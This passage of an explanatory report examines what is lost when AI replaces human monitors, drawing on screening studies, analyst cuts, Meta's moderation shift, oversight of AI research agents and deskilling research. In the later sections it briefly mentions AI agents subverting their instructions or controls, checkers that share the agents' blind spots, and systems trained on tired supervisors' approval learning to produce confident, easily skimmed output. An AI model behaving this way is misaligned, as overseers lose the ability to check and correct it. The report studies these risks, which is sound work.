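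Radiologists had found 5,977 (77 percent) of the 7,789 known cancers at screening. The other 1,812 were interval cancers, meaning that doctors diagnosed them within two years of a screening that had found no cancer.

Many interval cancers are impossible to see on the earlier scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at 119 Swiss cases and found visible signs of cancer in only 31 percent. The last column below applies that percentage to the Norwegian figures, to leave out cancers that no radiologist could have caught.

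| Scans the AI clears | Cancers among them | Found by radiologists | Human catch rate on the AI's misses | Counting only visible cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,539 | 423 | 27% | 55% |
| 70% | 732 | 107 | 15% | 36% |
| 50% | 363 | 21 | 6% | 16% |

After the same adjustment, radiologists had found 91 percent of all visible cancers but only 16 to 55 percent of the cancers that the AI would have cleared. An organisation would badly overestimate what radiologists would add to the AI if it based its prediction on their overall detection rate.

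The catch rate also falls as the AI clears fewer scans, probably because the cancers it still misses are the faintest. The same could happen when a developer improves a system, so an organisation should measure the catch rate again after every major update.

The adjusted figures are rough. The share of visible cancers may be lower among scans the AI found unsuspicious, in which case the radiologists did better than the last column suggests. But the data leave out cancers that everyone missed and that caused no symptoms within two years, which makes the radiologists look better than they were.

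People and the AI can miss different cancers even when the catch rate is low. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that only one of the two had found. Those the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 millimetres for those that people missed. Even at the 70 percent setting, removing the radiologists would have meant missing 107 cancers that they had found, though they would also have had about 712,000 fewer scans to read.

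Results from medicine may not carry over to work where the AI lacks knowledge that people have. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that programmers write for AI agents. In 78 percent of cases where people and an AI had reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised at least one concern that the AI had missed. The AI mostly commented on formatting and broken references, while people noticed what was missing or out of date. The 78 percent is not a catch rate, because a person who found one of the AI's ten misses would count the same as a person who found all ten.

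Errors may change after the human monitors leave, especially where someone profits from the errors. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 false claims a year and its AI misses 50. Its staff catch 10 percent of those, so 45 get through, and dismissing the staff seems to let through only five more. But if people learn what the AI overlooks and submit 100 additional false claims, 150 could get through. The insurer could not predict this increase from a catch rate measured on last year's claims.

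### How to measure the catch rate

The insurer should measure the catch rate while it still has its monitors, by letting them and the AI check the same claims separately. The monitors must not see the AI's verdicts, which could influence theirs. Someone then has to establish which claims really contained errors. The estimate is

human catch rate on the AI's misses = AI misses that people caught ÷ all AI misses.

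The denominator is hard to estimate because errors that both the monitors and the AI missed appear in neither set of flags. Old claims are the easiest place to look for these errors, since time may have revealed what was wrong with them. But if the insurer's archive lists only errors that its monitors caught, the monitors will appear to catch 100 percent of the AI's misses. The archive also needs errors that came to light through customer complaints, lawsuits or outside audits, and even then it will omit errors that nobody found.

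Investigating a random sample of new claims avoids this problem but takes a lot of work. If 10,000 claims contain 300 errors, an AI that catches 95 percent of them misses only 15. If the monitors caught nine of those 15, their estimated catch rate for the AI's misses would be 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 32 to 84 percent, which is too wide to base a staffing decision on. Narrowing it to about ten points either way takes roughly 100 misses, and the insurer would have to investigate some 67,000 claims to find them.

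Planting errors is a cheaper way to get enough cases. The insurer can run many planted errors through the AI, keep those it misses, and mix them into the monitors' ordinary work. The result will be reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real ones. Litvak's early planted errors were so obvious that the AI systems caught nearly all of them, and even the final set may not match the mistakes researchers make.

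Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial check that works when nobody knows the right answers. Both checkers judge a statement and its opposite separately, such as "the damage happened before the policy began" and "the damage happened after the policy began". If exactly one of the two must be true, a checker that accepts both has made an error, and if both checkers accept both, they share that error. Counting these cases gives a minimum for the errors they have in common. The check misses every case in which both confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

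The insurer should also calculate the catch rate by money as well as by number. In Dyck and colleagues' whistleblower study, journalists accounted for 13 percent of the frauds exposed by outsiders, but 24 percent when the researchers weighted each fraud by its fines and settlements. Monitors who catch only a tenth of the AI's misses could still be worth keeping if that tenth includes the most expensive ones.

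## What changes when AI takes the monitors' place

When a brokerage closed its research department, it did not replace its analysts. Hedge funds and others made up for some of the loss, but only where it suited them. An employer who replaces monitors with AI intends it to do their work, so the loss may be smaller than the broker studies suggest, and detection may even improve. The evidence so far comes mainly from stock research and content moderation (deciding which posts a social media site should remove). There is much less evidence on AI development, where the amount of work to check is also growing.

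### Stock research after the Berenberg cuts

Berenberg made its cuts on 5 November 2026. Butcher reported that about 40 people lost their jobs, 30 of them in equity research. The bank said it was "actively integrating cutting-edge AI into our research capabilities" and would keep delivering "the same comprehensive, high-quality services". It gave no figures and did not say which companies its analysts would stop covering or what the AI would do instead.

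It will be hard to learn much from these cuts. Berenberg chose whom to dismiss, so Kelly and Ljungqvist would have left the bank out of their study. Berenberg also changed its tools and its staff at around the same time, so any later change in the quality of its research could come from either.

Other banks have been losing analysts too. The data firm Substantive Research counted 736 mid-tier analysts who left the market between 2023 and 2026, according to the investment magazine IPE. Nobody has established how many of them left because of AI. The firm also said that 70 percent of large asset managers expect AI to take over "maintenance" research, the routine coverage of companies.

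AI can make the analysts who stay better at their work. *Beyond Automation*, by Shanthikumar and Yoo, links investment banks' spending on AI to their analysts' output. At banks that had invested more, analysts updated their forecasts sooner after companies filed annual reports, particularly once the filings came in a format that machines read easily. These analysts also made bolder and better forecasts, took part in more earnings calls, and began covering new companies and industries. The launch of AskResearchGPT, Morgan Stanley's in-house research tool, had similar results. Shanthikumar and Yoo conclude that AI helped analysts read public documents faster, and that analysts used the time saved to find information the documents left out.

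This should help with monitoring, since an analyst who reads only what a company publishes depends on the company's honesty. Banks that invest heavily in AI may also hire better analysts, which would explain part of the result. The bigger problem for anyone planning cuts is that these gains came from analysts who kept their jobs and had more time. If a bank dismisses analysts because AI saves time, those who remain won't have that extra time.

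### Taking the AI away instead

Unlike the broker closures, which removed people, Italy's ban on ChatGPT removed the technology. The country's data protection authority blocked it for about a month in spring 2023. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts than the foreign ones during the ban, and the drop was larger among those who had a technical background or whose earlier reports looked as if they had used AI. Forecasts also became less accurate, investors reacted more strongly to earnings announcements, and bid-ask spreads widened.

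Taking AI away from analysts seems to do some of the same damage as taking analysts away from companies, since spreads and price movements at earnings announcements also grew when companies lost an analyst. The result on the number of forecasts is the most convincing because it compares analysts who cover the same company. The spreads are harder to interpret because the ban also took ChatGPT away from investors.

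A study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, cited in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023), found instead that spreads narrowed while ChatGPT was out of service. Some traders may use AI to gain an advantage over everyone else, so dealers would have less to fear from them during an outage. In that case, AI would narrow the gap between investors only if the less informed ones used it too.

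*When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift*, from the UB School of Management, describes a study in which the school's researchers scored companies by how much an AI could explain from their filings. After ChatGPT's release, information asymmetry and trading costs fell at the companies with high scores. However, small investors began to trade more alike, and AI influenced trading more after good news than after bad. Accounting errors and fraud are bad news, so the benefit was smaller where monitoring matters most.

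AI may help most at companies that nobody was watching. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* summarises a study by Bradshaw, Ma, Yost and Zou of about 76,000 articles on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish their own research. The proportion of articles written with AI rose from 1.6 to 13.5 percent after ChatGPT appeared, then fell steeply when the site enforced a ban in 2023. Writers who used AI published 33 percent more than those who didn't. At the peak of AI use, the proportion of companies with any coverage rose from about 40 to 47 percent, and shares became 5 to 6 percent easier to trade.

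Investors learned less from the AI-assisted articles. Trading volume rose by 8 percent around the publication of an AI-assisted article, compared with 15.6 percent for one written without AI. For a small company, an article with little information is probably better than none, but it may not make the managers any more careful. A single analyst did little to restrain the companies in Lindsey and Mola's study, and an article that mostly repeats a company's own filings would worry its managers even less.

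### More material for fewer people to read

AI gives an analyst more to read but no more time to read it. In December 2023 the financial data service FactSet gave its subscribers an AI assistant called Mercury at no extra cost. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) compares reports that cited FactSet with reports that relied on other services, before and after the launch, using nearly 47,000 observations from January 2022 to October 2024.

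Relative to the others, the FactSet reports came to draw on 26 percent more sources, cover 24 percent more topics and use 21 percent more methods of analysis. They also appeared sooner after earnings announcements, but their forecasts became less accurate, mainly among analysts who covered complex groups of companies, worked in small teams or had to revise several forecasts on the same day. Analysts with lighter workloads showed little or no decline in accuracy.

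The assistant's information was apparently good enough, but busy analysts could not take it all in. To check the quality of the information, Xue and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict earnings from the signals in the reports, the companies' accounts and other analysts' recent forecasts. The model's accuracy did not fall, even for the reports by busy analysts.

The researchers could see which reports cited FactSet but not who had used Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about 25 to nearly 50 percent, with the largest increases at smaller brokerages and among larger teams, so the later reports came partly from different people. The researchers adjusted for lasting differences between analysts. They also found no similar change among users of three rival services, which makes an industry-wide trend an unlikely explanation.

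Suppose a bank has 100 analysts who cover eight companies each, the average in Kelly and Ljungqvist's study. It gives them all AI tools and dismisses 30 of them without dropping any companies. The other 70 now cover 11.4 companies each, an increase of 43 percent. They have more information and less time to think about it, the combination associated with worse forecasts. Clients would receive richer reports sooner, and might not notice for a while that the forecasts had worsened.

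The statistical model did slightly better than the analysts on average, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss the other 70 as well, because the model relied on the analysts' reports and recent forecasts. Without the analysts, it would have had only the companies' accounts.

In an older test that raises a similar concern, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 7,114 earnings releases and asked it to predict earnings a year ahead. The model came close to analysts' accuracy when it picked out the same financial measures as they did, and fell short otherwise. It picked out those measures more reliably for companies that many analysts covered, perhaps because its training data contained more about them. Its forecasts were less accurate for periods after its training data ended, but its reported confidence did not fall consistently.

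These results are out of date, because today's models are far more capable. There seems to be no comparable published test of them, so a bank would have to run its own. It should look separately at companies that few analysts cover, because if the old pattern persists, AI is least reliable on the companies that have the fewest people to correct it.

All of this research measures forecasts, trading or coverage, not whether anyone caught misstatements. AI can restore some of the information that investors lose when an analyst leaves, but no one has tested whether it would also question a figure that doesn't fit and get an answer from the company.

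### Content moderation at Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is replacing human checking on a much larger scale. In March 2026, it announced that it would gradually hand more moderation to new AI systems and rely less on outside firms (Meta, 2026). Those firms, which include Accenture, supply people to review posts, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

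By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, and the company wanted to raise that to 90 percent by the end of the year, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Although the headline refers to staff, the figures are shares of the work, so they don't show how many reviewers have left. Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs across the company that spring, a tenth of its workforce, according to *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (The Straits Times, 2026). The campaign group APC writes in *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that the cuts included people on the teams that deal with abuse and disinformation.

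At Meta, people still write the rules, train and test the AI, and decide appeals over disabled accounts. Before a system makes real decisions, Meta compares it with the company's most experienced reviewers, according to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026).

In November, employees told the *Guardian* that the change had been "a mess", according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They described "skeleton teams" and said that the AI often misjudged nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that broke no rules. Users also found it harder to get mistakes corrected. One employee tried to raise a problem with certain teams and found that the teams no longer existed.

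Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average when acting against content that broke its rules, and found 10 percent more violations. Both sides could be right, because an average can hide large differences between languages. In the invented figures below, human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, most in English.

| | Mistakes by human reviewers | Mistakes by AI | Change |
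|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 560 | −30% |
| Other languages | 200 | 310 | +55% |
| All languages | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

Employees who dealt with complaints in other languages would see far more mistakes than before, even though Meta could truthfully report 13 percent fewer overall. This matters because mistakes can do more harm in some places than in others. APC points to past cases in which online abuse that Meta failed to control turned into persecution offline.

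The importance of finding 10 percent more violations depends on how many there were to find. If reviewers catch 60 percent of violations, the increase brings the detection rate to 66 percent, but if they catch 20 percent, it brings the rate only to 22 percent. Meta also compared the AI with people, but the decision to remove reviewers depends on how many of the violations the AI misses they would have caught.

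Some of the early tests found much bigger gains. Meta reported that one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and that another found twice as much sexual solicitation as reviewers did while making over 60 percent fewer mistakes. If the later averages cover the same kinds of work, other areas must have improved much less or got worse. An organisation in Meta's position could use these differences to decide where to keep people.

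### What Meta's published records add

Meta regularly publishes two measures of its moderation. The first is precision, the share of removals that were correct. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label a sample of the posts the company has acted on, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was just over 90 percent on Facebook and just over 87 percent on Instagram, Social Media Today reported. By mid-2026 it was about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Wrong removals on Instagram therefore fell from nearly 13 to about 8 percent of all removals while AI was taking on more of the work.

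This is good evidence against a general collapse in accuracy, at least up to June. But a company can raise precision by removing only the most obvious violations. Meta's other measure, prevalence, is a check on this because it estimates how much of what people view breaks the rules. Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of content in the first half of 2026. On Facebook, nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11 to 0.07–0.08 percent of views, a drop Meta credits to AI. Violent and graphic content rose by about a third, from 0.15–0.16 to 0.20–0.21 percent, which Meta attributes to world events.

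Neither measure resolves the dispute with the employees. The figures end in June, when AI did half of the review, but the employees spoke in November. Meta also gives only one worldwide precision figure for each platform, so a decline in smaller languages could easily go unnoticed.

Prevalence may soon become harder to interpret. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would also use AI to help measure it. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 views are of harmful posts that the moderating AI missed, and the measuring AI recognises only 40 of them because it tends to miss similar posts. Reported prevalence would be 0.04 percent instead of 0.10, and moderation would seem to have improved.

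People make labelling mistakes too. Late in 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributed the increase to better training and procedures for its reviewers. If the new labels were right and nothing else had changed, the old ones had missed roughly a third of the nudity. A company that changes who does the labelling should have the old and new labellers judge the same posts for a while, so it can tell a change in measurement from a change in content.

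### Whether outsiders can check

Independent reviewers could check Meta's figures if they could see the posts. Under EU law, users can take a dispute with a social media company to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the company in 59 percent of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). More than 80 percent of the eligible disputes it received concerned Facebook or Instagram.

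People complain when they think a decision was wrong, so 59 percent is not an error rate and doesn't contradict Meta's precision figures. Most of these cases also came before the big shift to AI. More worryingly, the centre received over 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but the companies supplied enough content for it to decide fewer than 150.

If a harmful post is still online, the centre can follow a link to the post and judge it. Once a company has removed a post or an account, outsiders depend on the company to show them what was there. Wrong removals, which Meta's employees say the AI often makes, are therefore harder for outsiders to check than harmful posts left up.

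When staff leave, a company may also lose informal ways of correcting errors. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, examined the case of an Instagram user who had posted threats against a journalist. According to *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, Meta escalated its review after the journalist complained to employees she knew. One of the employees who spoke to the *Guardian* said that even users who know someone at Meta now often can't reach anyone who can help. This was never a fair system, because few people have such contacts, but a company that counts only completed reviews won't notice when it stops working.

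Better data could show whether the AI is worse in some languages. Meta could draw random posts in each major language, including posts nobody had flagged, and have experienced reviewers label them without seeing the AI's decision. It could then publish detection and false-alarm rates for the AI alone, reviewers alone and both together. It should also report how many wrong removals it reverses in each language and how long that takes. An outside body would need access to the same posts to confirm the results.

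Since Meta is introducing the systems in phases, it could also choose at random which languages switch first and use the others as controls. If the AI made no more mistakes than reviewers in the smaller languages, the employees' main complaint would be wrong or out of date. If it made more, Meta would know which languages still needed reviewers.

### When AI does the research on AI

AI companies increasingly use AI agents to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects oversight. It distinguishes a company's oversight capacity from its oversight demand, which is how much checking the work needs. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved.

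Automation can widen the gap between the oversight a company needs and the oversight its people can provide. The company may employ fewer researchers, and those who stay may know the code less well because they no longer write it. The agents also produce more code and experiments than people did, and may make more mistakes. By contrast, a bank that dismisses analysts has no more companies to watch than before. Faster progress can also raise the stakes of each decision.

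The figures below are invented. They assume that checking one change to the code takes half an hour.

| Each week | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 20 | 10 |
| Hours each spends checking | 10 | 20 |
| Total hours of checking | 200 | 200 |
| Changes to check | 400 | 2,000 |
| Hours needed to check them all | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share of changes checked | 100% | 20% |

Each researcher spends twice as long on checking, but 80 percent of the changes now go unchecked. The company could still report the extra time as a greater commitment to oversight. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the time staff spend on oversight together with other measures, including the number of researchers, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, the agents' permissions, and incidents in which an AI subverts its instructions or controls. They also propose looking back at how well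 oversight worked, which would come closest to a detection rate but takes the most effort.

Automation could also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. An automated checker that reliably cleared 1,600 of the 2,000 changes would leave 400, as many as the ten researchers have time to read. But a checker that runs on a similar model may miss the same problems the agents miss, so the researchers should also check a random sample of the changes it clears.

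Researchers who no longer do routine work could spend more time on oversight, but as with the analysts, that depends on how their employer uses the time. Chan and colleagues note that companies may use it to make AI more capable, which would add to the work that needs checking.

Public evidence on which of these is happening is thin. Companies publish figures on how much of their code AI writes, and Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet, Google's parent company, as reporting 50 percent of new code. But no leading developer seems to have published how many hours its staff spend supervising agents. Chan and colleagues also say it is unclear how often errors introduced by AI get past human review. Outsiders can see that the amount to check is growing, but they can't tell whether the checking has kept up.

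Early in 2026, leaders at Meta, which also develops AI, considered cutting many teams by up to 60 percent and having small groups of "talent-dense" staff supervise AI agents. They dropped the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology did not work as well as they had hoped, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which draws on a Reuters investigation.

Meta's cuts were still large. It laid off about 10 percent of its engineers and moved another 20 to 30 percent of its infrastructure and product teams to data labelling for AI training, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Several failures followed. In one, people could take over an Instagram account by asking an AI support assistant to change the account's email address. Hutchinson put the number of accounts affected at about 20,000. Companies had security flaws long before they used AI,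 and nobody outside Meta can tell whether a full team would have caught this one. But the assistant was new, so counting the old support system's errors would not have predicted the flaw.

### How this differs from losing an analyst

Replacing monitors with AI differs from the cases in the broker studies in the ways below, some of which make the loss smaller and others larger.

| | Broker closures and mergers | Replacement by AI | Likely effect on the loss |
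|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | None, although hedge funds and managers filled part of the gap | AI does some or all of the checking | Smaller, if the AI catches what the people caught |
| How many monitors leave | Usually one of about eleven | About 30 of 100 analysts at Berenberg; Meta wants AI to do 90% of content review | Larger, because fewer people remain to catch what others miss |
| Shared errors | Rival firms employed the analysts, who could contradict each other | One system, or several similar ones, may check every case | Larger, if the same mistake gets past every check |
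| Speed | 43 closures over about eight years, and most companies later regained coverage | Meta planned to go from 50% to 90% in about six months | Larger at first, although one update can also correct an error everywhere |
| Whether outsiders can look | Anyone could compare forecasts with later earnings | Outsiders rarely see removed posts or an AI company's internal code | Harder to measure, so the loss may last longer |

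## How checking skill fades among the people who remain

An organisation can keep all its monitors and still lose much of their ability to catch errors. Once an automated checker does most of the checking, monitors practise less, see its verdict before forming their own, and go long stretches with nothing going wrong. An estimate of what people add to the AI can therefore be out of date a year later, even if the staff and software are the same.

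### Lost skill, deference and lost attention

Monitors may lose the skill to recognise errors, even when they look hard. They may keep the skill but accept the AI's verdict when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. Or they may stop paying attention and approve cases after a glance. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, similarly distinguish between a reviewer whose competence has declined, one who defers to the tool, and one who has lost track of the situation.

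An insurer can tell these problems apart by planting the same kinds of errors under different conditions. The figures below are invented, and each of the last three columns assumes that monitors have only one of the problems.

| | No problem | Lost skill | Deference | Lost attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught in an announced test, AI off | 60% | 35% | 60% | 60% |
| Errors caught in an announced test, AI on but wrong | 60% | 35% | 25% | 60% |
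| Errors caught in ordinary work, AI off | 60% | 35% | 60% | 30% |
| Time spent on each claim | Normal | Normal or longer | Short once the AI has given a verdict | Short throughout |

An announced test without the AI mostly measures skill, because people who know they are being tested usually try. Deference to the AI shows up only on errors that the AI misses, because a monitor who copies its answers looks excellent whenever the AI is right.

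Deference is also hard to prevent through training. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people using an imperfect aid overlooked what it failed to flag and followed its bad advice. Experts made the same errors, and neither training nor instructions prevented them.

An insurer therefore needs to test its monitors on the AI's misses with the AI's verdicts hidden, to measure their skill, and again with the verdicts visible, to learn how many misses they will catch at work. In the earlier example, monitors who could not see the verdicts caught nine of the AI's 15 misses. If they catch only four when they see its approval first, they have missed five more through deference, even though nobody has lost any skill.

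### Bainbridge's argument and the evidence from pilots

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate the routine work and leave people to handle whatever the machine can't. But doing the routine work had kept those people in practice and aware of what the system was doing. As the automation improves, they step in less often and are less prepared when they must.

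A common example of fading skill is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the automatic system handed control to the crew after detecting faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled. But the accident report listed the lack of any training in manual handling at high altitude as a contributing cause, which suggests the pilots had never learned the skill rather than forgotten it.

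*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested which manual flying skills pilots keep. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers observed 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and turned off more and more of the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reported that they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the aircraft's position was "flat-out intellectual work".

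The sample was small, and the study compared levels of automation rather than the same pilots before and after years of using it. But its results are consistent with a broader 1998 review of skill retention, cited by Gan and Gan, which found that without practice, people lose cognitive skills and skills that demand accuracy faster than physical ones. This is a concern for anyone who checks claims, accounts or code, because almost all of that work is cognitive.

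Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Gan and Gan describe a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which 126 randomly chosen airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. The amount they had flown recently predicted their performance better than their total flight experience or the time since flight school. Pilots who enjoy flying by hand may both practise more and fly better, so the study doesn't prove that practice made the difference. Even so, regulators require recent practice from airline pilots and reactor operators. Employers should be wary of treating a monitor's years of service as evidence of current skill.

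### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence on AI comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on, so doctors could not choose which patients got it.

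The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change because doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 percent. The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower.

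Doctors call this measure the adenoma detection rate. Like a count of reported errors, it depends on how many adenomas there are to find as well as on the share that doctors catch. If 40 percent of patients had an adenoma throughout, the doctors would have gone from detecting adenomas in 71 percent of those patients to detecting them in 56 percent. But if they had stayed at 71 percent, a fall in the share of patients with adenomas from 40 to about 32 percent would have produced the same result.

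The patients were slightly younger after the AI arrived, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The adjustment accounts for both differences, but not for everything that changed when Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres filled the free places from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The patients from the waiting lists may have differed in ways the researchers did not record, and doctors may have hurried because they were busier.

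Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the examinations with AI. This is also below the earlier rate without AI, although the difference could be due to chance. The doctors might have got worse even with help, but a group of patients with fewer adenomas would also lower both later rates, which is another reason for caution.

The results varied widely between centres. The later figures in this table follow from the published totals.

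| Centre | Before AI | After AI arrived, without using it | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The rate fell most at the two centres where it started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. But regression should also have raised the rate at the centres that started low, and it fell at all four.

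If the decline was real, it is unclear which kind of failure caused it. The AI was off, so the doctors were not accepting a wrong answer from it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the system and were less focused and motivated without it. The researchers also argue that the passage of time did not cause the decline, because the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. The same reasoning makes a sudden loss of skill harder to believe and lost attention more likely. Data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel would have helped to settle the question, but the researchers had none.

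### Replies and later studies

In a published reply with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have redirected their effort. A doctor who expects the AI to spot growths might concentrate on exposing every part of the bowel or on judging which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if an organisation fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials.

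Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
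|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, so a moderate loss is still possible. The less experienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

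Both studies may be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade after doctors stop using AI, which would fit lost attention better than lost skill. Even a temporary decline would be a problem for an employer whose AI fails without warning, because the monitors would have to work unaided that same day.

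*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 examinations at one Japanese centre over three years, half of them with AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. But a letter in response, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that without AI, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often and also found more of the larger adenomas. The letter suggests that the AI draws doctors' eyes to trivial growths. The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed despite careful matching. But if the letter is right, the harm occurs while the AI is on, and a test of unaided skill would not detect it.

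Together, the studies make a decline in unaided detection plausible but far from inevitable. The 6-point decline in the Polish study is a reason for an organisation to measure how well its own monitors detect problems unaided, but it is a poor estimate of how much their detection has declined.

### People who supervise AI agents

A doctor using a system that marks growths on a screen still has to steer the instrument and keep looking, while an AI agent does the whole task and the person only approves it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this kind of supervision wears down the abilities it requires.

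An AI agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. Most requests are harmless, so people start approving them without checking, which the paper calls approval fatigue. The agent also does the work that used to keep its supervisors in practice, and they lose track of what it is doing. When it makes a serious mistake, they are less skilled, less attentive and less aware of the situation than if they had done the work themselves.

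Mitchell and colleagues add that this could also change the AI. Developers often train systems on people's approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will reward that kind of output, which makes supervision even harder.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people will find it harder to adapt to agents than they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and because agents are improving faster than people can adjust. They agree that better explanations would help, but not enough to solve the problem, since tired people don't read explanations closely and a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

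This is a position paper with no new data, and some of its claims are better supported than others. Interviews with developers and their own accounts of the work support the claim about approval fatigue. The training loop is a hypothesis. The argument about skill loss relies heavily on research into people who use AI to write, study or program, rather than supervise it. The reply about search engines gives reasons why adapting to agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people fail to adapt.

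### Whether help from AI has to weaken skill

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment on a closely related question, whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

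The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points, although the paper and a summary by the AI company Anthropic both put it at 17. The AI group was not significantly faster on average. The gap was largest on debugging (finding out what is wrong with code and why), the part of the quiz closest to a monitor's job. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone.

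Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
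| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

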